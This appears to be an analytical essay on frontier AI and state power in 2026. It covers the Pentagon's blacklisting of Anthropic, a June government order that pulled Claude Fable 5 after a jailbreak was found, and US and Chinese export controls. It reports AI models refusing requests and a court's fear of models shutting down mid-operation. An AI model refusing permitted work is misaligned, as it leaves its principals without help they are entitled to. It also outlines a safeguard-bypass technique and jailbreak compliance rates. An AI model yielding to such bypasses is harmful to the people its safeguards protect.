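The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't account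 for what AI could do to monitor Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

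Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. No American company had ever received this label, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review.

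The government's main argument is that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military uses a lawful product. Voters elect the president and the Congress that makes the law, but they don't elect Anthropic's executives. If every supplier added its own rules, the military's powers would depend on its suppliers' ethics. The Pentagon also worried that having to ask for an exception in the middle of an operation could be disastrous. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed one.

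This is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon buy from someone else, but a less convincing one for punishing Anthropic. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal as Anthropic's relationship with the department broke down. "Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because surveillance law is out of date and the executive branch often interprets it in secret before any court does.

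The courts disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and exceeded its powers under one of the two laws. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but she found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models and noted that officials were still discussing Mythos with the company. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

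On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by a 2-1 vote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. It cited the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

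Lin found that Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and couldn't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. This answers the fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off, but Claude itself might still refuse a task. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Pentagon could test for refusals before using a model, though, and Lin noted that the government didn't explain in its record why testing wouldn't be enough.

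On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of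 its supply chain.

Anthropic gave up a lot of business over these two uses, which is good evidence that its concern extends to its own government. But the concern has limits. The ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans. The objection to autonomous warfare was largely about reliability, so that objection could disappear as models improve. In June, Amodei accepted that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons against foreign adversaries.

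The dispute also shows how little one company can do. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contracts, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. According to the California Law Review article, the military kept using Claude to process targets after the ban, during the March strikes on Iran, because Claude was too deeply built into classified systems to remove quickly.

### Safeguards

Laws and technical controls would be harder for a government to escape than one supplier's terms. Amodei and Forethought have proposed several.

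| Safeguard | Proposed by | What it would prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make autonomous weapons answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers, possibly through an off switch | Amodei | A leader using machines to carry out orders that soldiers would refuse | The leader could take control of the switch |
| Ban fully autonomous weapons at home, including for police | Amodei | Their use against protesters or a legislature | The army would still own machines built for foreign wars |
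| Stop agencies from buying bulk data on Americans | Amodei | Mass profiling without a warrant | It wouldn't cover data the state collects itself |
| Give people facing government action AI as good as the government's | Amodei | Officials overwhelming a person with better legal analysis | Hard to apply to secret models |
| Divide command of military AI and buy it from several developers | Forethought | One person, or one company's hidden loyalties, controlling the forces | Different systems may share the same flaws |
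| Have outsiders audit models, with access to their weights and training data | Forethought | Hidden loyalties | Auditors may have weaker AI than the developer |

The limit on buying data is the most urgent, because agencies can use today's models to analyze what they buy. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar records from data brokers without a warrant. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in April 2024, by 219 to 199, but the Senate never voted on it.

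Equal access to AI would matter most in ordinary cases. If a tax agency used a frontier model to search ten years of someone's records for mistakes, that person could use an equally good one to check the agency's claims. Equal access would make selective enforcement harder, though it wouldn't stop a coup.

The hardest rule to write is one for when a military AI should refuse an order. Forethought wants such systems to refuse unlawful orders even when a commander insists they are legal, but the appeals court's majority worried about models that stop working during an operation. Both concerns are valid, because a system that refuses too readily could lose a battle and one that never refuses could help overthrow a government. Congress could reduce the conflict by naming a few orders that no military AI may carry out, such as using force to stop a legislature from meeting, and by requiring tests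 before deployment to check that systems refuse them. Refusing these orders would hinder the military almost not at all in a foreign war, and neither the president nor a company would set the limits alone.

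## Examine what happens to safety standards and international rules

Competition over frontier AI can weaken the rules meant to keep it safe in three ways. A government that fears falling behind may skip tests and avoid regulation. A government whose companies lead can decide who else gets the best models, even though it has a stake in the decision. Countries without frontier AI can end up depending on decisions in Washington or Beijing that they have no part in.

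### Whether a close race weakens safety work

In its May paper, Anthropic argues that a near-tie between American and Chinese labs would make safety work harder. Companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models sooner and cut prudent testing, and governments might delay regulation for fear of falling behind. Anthropic says a large American lead would ease this pressure and give Washington more influence over AI safety in China.

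The pressure is plausible, and formal models of racing assume something like it, but American policy in 2026 didn't follow the prediction closely. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had generally favored deregulation, partly because it feared losing its edge over China. Yet in June, with Chinese developers close behind, the administration took much more control over frontier models. An executive order of June 2 asked companies to submit new models for testing 30 days before release. After lobbying, officials had reportedly cut the period from 90 days, so industry pressure seems to have weakened the rule but not prevented it.

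A month is 11% of a nine-month lead and 25% of a four-month lead, while three months is 33% and 75%. A developer would lose less of its lead to testing than these percentages suggest, because it can keep training its next model while testers examine the last one. Chatham House criticizes checks just before release for this reason, writing that they don't slow the frontier. Fear of falling behind is therefore a weak reason to refuse a 30-day test, though it would be a better reason to refuse a halt to training.

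Anthropic's argument also leaves out competition between American companies. In April, OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind Claude Mythos Preview, roughly as close as the Chinese labs were, and a two-year lead over China would not reduce that domestic competition. A lead would also help only if companies used the time for safety work. The same paper says democracies should lead in adoption and worldwide distribution as well, and both reward early release.

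Close competition doesn't always reduce safety work, either. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on safeguards against hacking in the month before it released Claude Fable 5 in June. This is the company's own account, but it is some evidence of how a lab behaves under competition, which the usual figures on Chinese labs don't provide.

### What the figures on Chinese labs measure

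Anthropic says that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a test by CAISI, the US government's testing office, that used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards). DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

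The first figure measures only what labs publish, and a lab can test a model and keep the results to itself or give them only to a regulator. The second measures safety more directly, and the difference is too large to dismiss just because a rival government ran the test. But R1-0528 came out in May 2025, so it is now a year and a half old.

The gap in safeguards probably lasted into 2026, but the newer evidence is thin and the gap's present size is uncertain. According to Anthropic, an independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models did. The American and British test of Kimi K3 in July doesn't show whether this has changed, because the published scores measured how well the model could attack, not how readily it refused.

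Even up-to-date figures wouldn't show that close competition caused the gap. Chinese labs had weak safeguards in 2025, when they trailed by about seven months on average. Chinese regulators also have different requirements. Under a technical standard of February 2024, chatbots open to the Chinese public should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, calls China's regulations for such services unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. Most of the rules concern what a chatbot may tell the public, so a Chinese model can satisfy them and still help a hacker who knows a simple trick to get past its safeguards.

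Some Chinese work also addresses the more severe risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing them, covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for better measures to guard against loss of control. Webster relays a caution from Matt Sheehan, another China specialist, that "control" in this speech means more than stopping an AI system from going rogue. Anthropic acknowledges that growing numbers of Chinese researchers worry about safety, but says their labs' practices still lag behind those of American labs.

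The evidence supports the claims that Chinese models have had weaker protection against misuse and that releasing their weights makes the problem worse, but not that China has no safety rules or that an American lead would improve safety rules.

### The order of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards to block dangerous hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, who could use it to find and fix software flaws.

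Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). About a day later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from providing either model to any foreign person without a license. The restriction applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

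The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

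Anthropic later tested the method on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too.

On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, at the cost of blocking more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government four things:

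- early access to important new models and their safeguards;
- quick warning of serious jailbreaks and misuse;
- staff and compute for joint security research;
- help in developing a common, voluntary standard for the industry.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

There is a reasonable case for the government's caution. Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable was the same model behind a set of filters. An official who learned of one hole in the filters might well have suspected others. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, said the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

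But the order's terms fit this purpose badly. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and the foreign partners who lost access to Mythos 5 were using it for defense. The law the government chose better explains why the order barred foreigners. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if it happens in California.

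It is unsettled whether those rules cover a hosted model. Rasser, citing an analysis in the Harvard Law Review, notes that when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal powers.

### A gatekeeper with interests of its own

American analysts mostly criticized how the government made the decision. Rasser noted that the order came only months after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so some would call it retaliation. His own argument doesn't depend on the motive. Even if the evidence was sound, he wrote, the government had no trusted process for checking it and ended up taking one technology company's word over another's. He wants Congress to create a review agency that can impose proportionate remedies and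 uses the same process for every developer. Anthropic similarly accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent procedure.

The agency that lifted the controls also promotes the industry. When Lutnick announced the decision, he said his department had worked to approve Fable 5 and "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A foreign government reading that could fairly wonder whether the decision was made on safety grounds.

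The testing arrangements create a more serious conflict. The June 2 executive order divided the work among several security bodies, including the NSA, and didn't give CAISI the central role, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The NSA also attacks foreign networks, and was reportedly using Mythos Preview to do so. Thirty days with a new model before its release would give the agency time to look for dangers, but could also give its hackers a head start. No public evidence shows that the NSA has used its testing access this way, but a rival state would have to assume that it might.

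Allies learned that their access was insecure. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took it away within days. Officials at the G7, the group of large Western economies and Japan, discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. Chatham House thought this would increase fears of a gap in cybersecurity between countries in the scheme and the rest. It concluded that the whole episode was bad for security because other countries couldn't predict what Washington would do next.

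When Beijing proposed its own export controls in October, the trade scholar Cui Fan defended them by noting that the United States, the European Union, Japan and others all manage technology exports. He also accused unnamed countries of holding back Chinese research, in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Cui was discussing export controls in general, but the June order had made his argument easier to make. Alvin Wang Graylin wrote in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main grievance at the Shanghai conference in July.

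### China's own controls

Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The Commerce Ministry led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, presents the idea as mirroring the American order.

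Beijing has good reasons to keep models open. Webster says open models put Chinese technology into products around the world, win goodwill and bring business to Chinese cloud companies. They also suit developers with too few chips to serve every user themselves. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks a growing danger of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is more likely to change it.

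The draft that followed on October 16 fits his guess. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. The Commerce Ministry said one aim was to stop the misuse of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). The draft would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defense, central government work or vital infrastructure. One Chinese researcher described the draft's tiers as a ban for "core" large models and restrictions for "important" ones.

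Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would stay outside the controls, and the ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. That promise implies that a developer may need permission before publishing a new model's weights. The ministry took comments until November 15 but required exporters to register certain transfers from the day it published the draft.

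So far, Chinese developers have continued to release downloadable models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download while the draft was pending, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear it can cut off access to open models but isn't doing so now. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models won't remain freely downloadable. That seems likely for models that are very good at hacking, but much less likely for the ordinary models that most foreign users need.

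Closure would have one benefit, since anyone who downloads an open model can remove its filters. Washington withdrew Fable 5 over just a small gap in its filters. If the danger is as great as both governments say, controlling only one country's models achieves little.

### States without frontier AI

Most countries depend on some part of the American technology industry, Chatham House observes, and others prefer Chinese open models. An official in Beijing put worldwide downloads of Chinese open-source models at over 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Downloads overstate the number of users, because one company's servers may fetch the same model thousands of times. The number of new models built from them is a better sign of dependence. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission,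 counted over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face.

A ministry that uses an American model over the internet can lose access to it in an evening, as every user of Fable 5 did. A ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, but it falls behind newer models. If open models trail the frontier by four months, a country that gets no new ones for a year will be 16 months behind. That gap would matter little for drafting letters but could matter a great deal for defending a power grid against attackers with newer models.

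Hedging between American and Chinese suppliers softens these losses, but it gives a small state no say over what either supplier does next.

Restrictions by either the United States or China harm shared safety research. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the June order shut non-American safety institutes out of the model. Chatham House argues that this weakens the evidence governments would need in a cross-border crisis. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, which removed some of the company's own researchers from the work. Chinese limits on open weights would harm outside researchers, who need a model's weights to look inside it. American companies keep the weights of their best models closed, so many of these researchers study Chinese models instead.

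International bodies can do little to fill the gap. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, with a new scientific report on the state of AI. But no global rule on frontier models would have much effect without the United States, and the Trump administration prefers deals with individual countries. Chatham House suggests that middle powers cooperate among themselves in the meantime. They could share evidence and prepare for emergencies, but they couldn't make either superpower give notice before cutting them off.

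### How to judge the damage

A state can restrict a dangerous model without harming international rules. Whether a decision harms them, even a decision to restrict nothing, depends mostly on whether it rests on published criteria, whether outsiders can check it, and whether other affected states have a say.

| Decision | Published criteria | Outside checks | Say for other states |
|---|---|---|---|
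| US order of June 12 | None; the letter gave no specific reasons | Some; Anthropic published its own tests and a customer sued | None; allies lost access without warning |
| US testing before release | A public order, but no agreed standard for when to block a model | Few, since intelligence agencies share the testing | None |
| China's October draft | A public list, though "core" and "important" leave much to officials | The text is open to comment; licensing decisions will be hard to challenge | None beyond sending in comments |

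China's draft was better than the American order on the first count, because Beijing published its proposal and invited comments, while Washington sent a private letter on a Friday afternoon. The United States does better on the second, because an American company can contradict the government in public and its customers can go to court. Neither country gives others any real say.

Better criteria are the easiest fix. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily people can find them. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's discovery would have scored close to zero on added ability. However, Anthropic proposed the scale after the event, knowing how its own case would come out, and all four companies sell AI. A government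 would need to adopt such a scale itself and have independent testers apply it.

Good criteria should let an outsider predict the next decision, which no one could have done in June. The government forced Fable 5 off the market for a capability that, if Anthropic's tests are right, Claude Haiku 4.5 also had. Haiku, a much smaller model, stayed on sale throughout.

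## Separate a concern about any powerful state from a concern about one actor

Washington and Beijing have both moved to restrict foreign access to their AI without giving other countries a say, so at least part of the worry about AI and state power applies to both. Other parts apply to only one of them. The Chinese government used software to pick out thousands of people for internment in Xinjiang, and the United States has done nothing comparable with AI. Anyone worried about a particular state should therefore work out whether the worry applies to every state in its position or only to that one.

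There are three grounds for concern about an actor with frontier AI:

- Capability is what it could do, given its models, compute, money and armed forces.
- Institutions are what would restrain it, such as courts, elections, a free press and officials who can refuse orders.
- Its record is what it has already done and what it says it intends to do.

A general concern about powerful states applies to any state that could do great harm with frontier AI and whose domestic institutions could do little to restrain it, even if it has behaved well so far. Anthropic's concern about powerful authoritarian systems with frontier AI is of this kind. A concern about one particular state must also rest on its past conduct. Otherwise, there is no reason to single out that state over another with the same capabilities and equally weak institutions.

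A record can change an estimate a great deal. Suppose that a fifth of states with weak courts would use frontier AI for mass repression if they had it. Of those that would, four in five have already done something similar with older tools. Of those that wouldn't, one in 20 has. For a state with such a record,

$$P(\text{would repress} \mid \text{bad record}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 0.80$$

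For a state with a clean record, the same calculation gives 5%. The figures are invented, but they show how two states with equally weak courts can warrant very different estimates. But a clean record is reassuring only if the state has had the chance to do what we are worried about. No government has yet commanded a large army of autonomous weapons, so a clean record on that is weak evidence of how any government would use one.

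### States, terrorists, criminals and companies

States aren't the only actors that could misuse frontier AI. The table compares them with the others.

| Actor | Resources | Can others deter it? | Legitimate uses of frontier AI | How long the harm could last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major state | Compute, armed forces, taxes, power over its companies | Usually, by other states; much less in how it treats its own people | Many, including defense | Decades, if it makes a regime impossible to remove |
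| Terrorists and lone attackers | Few, though some groups are patient | Poorly; some expect to die | None that need protecting | One attack could kill millions, but it wouldn't give the attackers lasting control |
| Criminal gangs | Money and some skill | Partly, by the police, unless a state shelters them | None that need protecting | Usually months or years |
| AI companies | The best models, the experts who build them, a great deal of compute; no army or police | Yes, by the law, as long as officials can see what they are doing | Many | Possibly decades, if a company secretly controls AI that a government relies on |

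Terrorists are dangerous partly because there are so many people who might become one. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei concedes that very few people want to kill as many others as possible, but warns that the motive "only has to materialize once". If ten million people could make a biological weapon with AI's help, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be

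$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{10^7} \approx 0.63$$

There are only a few major states, by contrast, and their rivals watch each of them closely.

A state that wants to dominate its rivals needs better AI than they have, but a terrorist needs only a model good enough for one attack, however far it trails the frontier. Amodei writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's tests suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Keeping China six months behind therefore does nothing to stop a terrorist with a downloaded model, and a filter that blocks questions about viruses does little to hold back a government with its own biologists. Rival states can also share an interest in stopping terrorists. Amodei is generally skeptical of international cooperation on AI, but he makes a partial exception for biological weapons because dictatorships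 don't want massive bioterrorist attacks either.

He nevertheless thinks people should probably worry "substantially more" about large actors that use AI to seize or hold power, mainly because of how long the harm could last. He argues that even if several states with powerful AI kept one another in check, each could still repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to resist with.

### Four tests

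Four questions help to separate a general concern from a specific one, and both from simple hostility:

1. Does the reason hold for every state that meets the conditions, including the speaker's own? If it doesn't, the speaker is relying on some other reason and should give it.
2. What evidence about the named actor does the claim add? If it adds none, the concern is general and the name is only an example.
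3. What change by that actor would end the concern? If nothing would, the actor has no reason to change.
4. Does the concern fall on a government, a ruling party, a company or a people? Evidence about a government is not evidence about everyone who holds its passport.

### Amodei's ranking of dangerous actors

Amodei's essay is a good case to test because it ranks actors openly. He worries about those with the most access to AI, the most political power or a history of repression, and puts them in order of severity:

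1. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP).
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI.
3. Non-democratic countries with large data centers but no frontier developers.
4. AI companies.

Amodei ranks democracies as a greater concern than every autocracy except China. He doesn't name one, but the United States, his own country, is the obvious example. His reason, that AI lets a government turn on its citizens without many people's cooperation, would apply to any government. He adds that some democracies' safeguards against this are already eroding.

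Amodei is less consistent about power over other countries. If a single country's military controlled very advanced AI and nobody else had it, he writes, a conflict would be like a war between humans and mice. That would be true whichever country it was, yet he wants the United States and its allies to gain predominance, contain autocracies and use their intelligence services to weaken them from within. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On the Adolescence of Technology* that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States. Amodei answers that democracies offer the best chance of countering autocracies. That may be right, but it doesn't explain what would protect a third country from a dominant coalition of democracies, since American courts and elections protect Americans much better than they protect foreigners.

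Amodei says he puts China first because it "most combines AI prowess, an autocratic government, and a high-tech surveillance state", not out of animus. These features match capability, institutions and record quite closely, so this is a concern about one actor. The evidence on China's record is strong for repression at home, which researchers have documented thoroughly in Xinjiang. It is weaker for propaganda through TikTok, where Amodei says only that the party "is believed" to be responsible. The evidence is weaker still for his suggestion that China might conquer the United States. That fear is based on what any state could do with a large enough lead, so it is a general concern.

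Amodei does not list steps that would move the party down his ranking, but his reasoning implies that it would drop if China fell behind in AI, stopped being an autocracy or dismantled its surveillance system. No government would choose to fall behind, and the party could end autocracy only by risking its own power. Dismantling surveillance is the one change it could make gradually, for example by shutting down the system that flagged people in Xinjiang, but Amodei doesn't discuss whether that would count. He also describes, without fully adopting it, the view that autocracy is unacceptable as a form of government once AI is powerful enough. If that became the standard, party leaders would gain nothing from partial restraint.

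Amodei is careful to blame the Chinese Communist Party rather than the Chinese people. The party comes first on his list, and he writes that the people are the most likely victims of its AI and have no say in what the party does. He is less precise about chips, which he argues against selling "to the CCP". Many of the buyers would be companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. The party has power over these companies, but they also want chips for ordinary business.

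Amodei ranks AI companies last, which is the hardest part of his ranking to defend and which Mowshowitz calls "curious". Amodei admits that the subject is awkward for the head of an AI company. He argues that companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so most of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious. This is a good reason to rank companies below major states, but not below countries that merely host data centers. By Amodei's own account, those countries can't push the frontier forward, whereas a company has the weights and the people who will build the next model, so companies should probably come third. To his credit, he wants outsiders to watch AI companies closely, and suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products as propaganda.

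### Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic acted on its concern about China by tightening its rules for customers. It already refused to sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still use it through their subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any organization subject to control from a place where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, wherever that organization operates. This includes any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places.

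Anthropic's rule also covers companies majority controlled by Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, drawing on the Financial Times, names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies that could lose access. The rule applies to direct customers and to organizations that use Claude through cloud services. Anthropic expected to lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. As written, the rule also covers companies that few people would think of as Chinese. Volvo Cars, for example, is based in Sweden, but the Chinese carmaker Geely owns well over half of it.

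Indirect ownership is hard to count. Suppose a Chinese firm owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a startup there. The Chinese firm's share of the startup is only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$, but the firm can decide what the startup does because each stake is a majority. Anthropic's announcement gives no method for such cases, but the broader ban on foreign control would presumably cover this one.

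The rule also applies to individuals. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) describes the version in force in November 2026, which excludes people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there, those companies' employees in any country, and companies controlled by people or organizations from there. The list of supported countries was the same as in May, although Russian media had reported a new ban.

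OpenAI and Google had narrower rules when Anthropic announced this rule. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and Google left mainland China off the list of places where developers could use its Gemini models. Those rules were based on location, so a Chinese company's office in Singapore could comply. A lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) described Anthropic's rule as the first formal, public ban of its kind.

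Anthropic's main reason was that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services. To its credit, Anthropic based this concern on the law rather than on anyone's character. But American law can compel companies too, as the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic showed. The important difference is that an American company can fight the order in an independent court.

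The list of countries doesn't match the word "authoritarian" either. In 2025 Anthropic offered Claude in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and two days before it announced the rule, it named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among its new investors. There is a case for treating these monarchies differently from China, since they have no frontier developers and are partners of the United States, but Anthropic mostly gave authoritarian rule as its reason.

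Anthropic also gave a commercial reason, that Chinese-controlled companies could use its models to compete with American and allied companies. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and they could cite this part of the announcement as evidence.

The announcement described what Chinese-controlled companies could do with Claude but gave no example of one that had done it. Evidence came later, from the Claude Code hacking campaign and the distillation cases. By July 2026 Anthropic was also closing workarounds that had let Chinese companies keep using Claude, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). This is good evidence for keeping out Chinese AI developers, but not for keeping out a Swedish carmaker.

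A company can escape the rule by changing owners. The announcement includes no exemption for good conduct, such as letting an auditor confirm that no data reaches the parent company, and lists no reform that would make a country eligible.

### When nationality stands in for conduct

Anthropic also has rules about conduct, such as its *Usage Policy* (2026), which "focuses on *how*" people use its products and applies to every user. These rules are fairer, but they work slowly against a careful opponent. A company that is distilling Claude can look like an ordinary customer for weeks, whereas Anthropic can often check who owns the company before it sends a prompt. Ownership is therefore a reasonable substitute for conduct when the customer is a large AI developer that its government could direct, but a much poorer one when the customer is a person.

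In October 2026, Claude users complained that Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand and that Anthropic hadn't confirmed nationality as the cause. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* found that some people with Chinese passports also lost access, while others passed the check and kept using Claude. By November 12, Anthropic had published no figures for checks or closures.

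These reports come from the users themselves, and the mixed results for Chinese passports suggest that a passport alone doesn't determine the outcome. Logging in from an unsupported country or using a resold account can lead to a check, and either might explain some of the closures. But the rule, as Meduza describes it, doesn't exclude a Russian citizen who lives in New Zealand and works for a local company. If Anthropic closed such an account because of the passport, it was enforcing a nationality rule it had never announced. It would also have been punishing the kind of person Amodei says he sympathizes with, since many Russians abroad left because they opposed their government.

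The bluntest use of nationality so far came from a democracy, the United States, whose order of June 12 put a British safety researcher in the same category as a Chinese intelligence officer.

### Whether "any powerful state" is a polite way to say China

One objection is that a general concern about powerful authoritarian states with frontier AI is really about China, because China is the only such state with developers near the frontier. Anthropic's May paper, for example, describes a scenario in which a Chinese lab, not a Saudi one, builds Mythos first. On this view, the general wording lets a company criticize China while appearing neutral.

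A condition can commit the speaker even if only one state meets it now. Anthropic's condition would cover a Gulf monarchy that built a frontier lab, or the United States if it stopped holding free elections, and would stop covering China if it became democratic. We can tell whether a speaker means a condition when applying it would hurt the speaker's own interests. So Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon counts in its favor, and its acceptance of Qatari money counts against it, though less heavily, because a minority investor can't direct the company's models.

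The objection is partly right about Anthropic's formula, which leaves out every elected government, however it behaves, but wrong about Amodei's ranking, where democracies come second. When a person's evidence is all about China, naming China is also more honest, because readers can then check the evidence and the Chinese government can respond to it.

### Whether it ignores real differences between political systems

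The opposite objection is that people who raise general concerns treat a democracy and a dictatorship alike. Anthropic could take its own government to court, and a Chinese developer could not expect to do the same. On this view, giving both governments the same warning ignores the most important fact about them.

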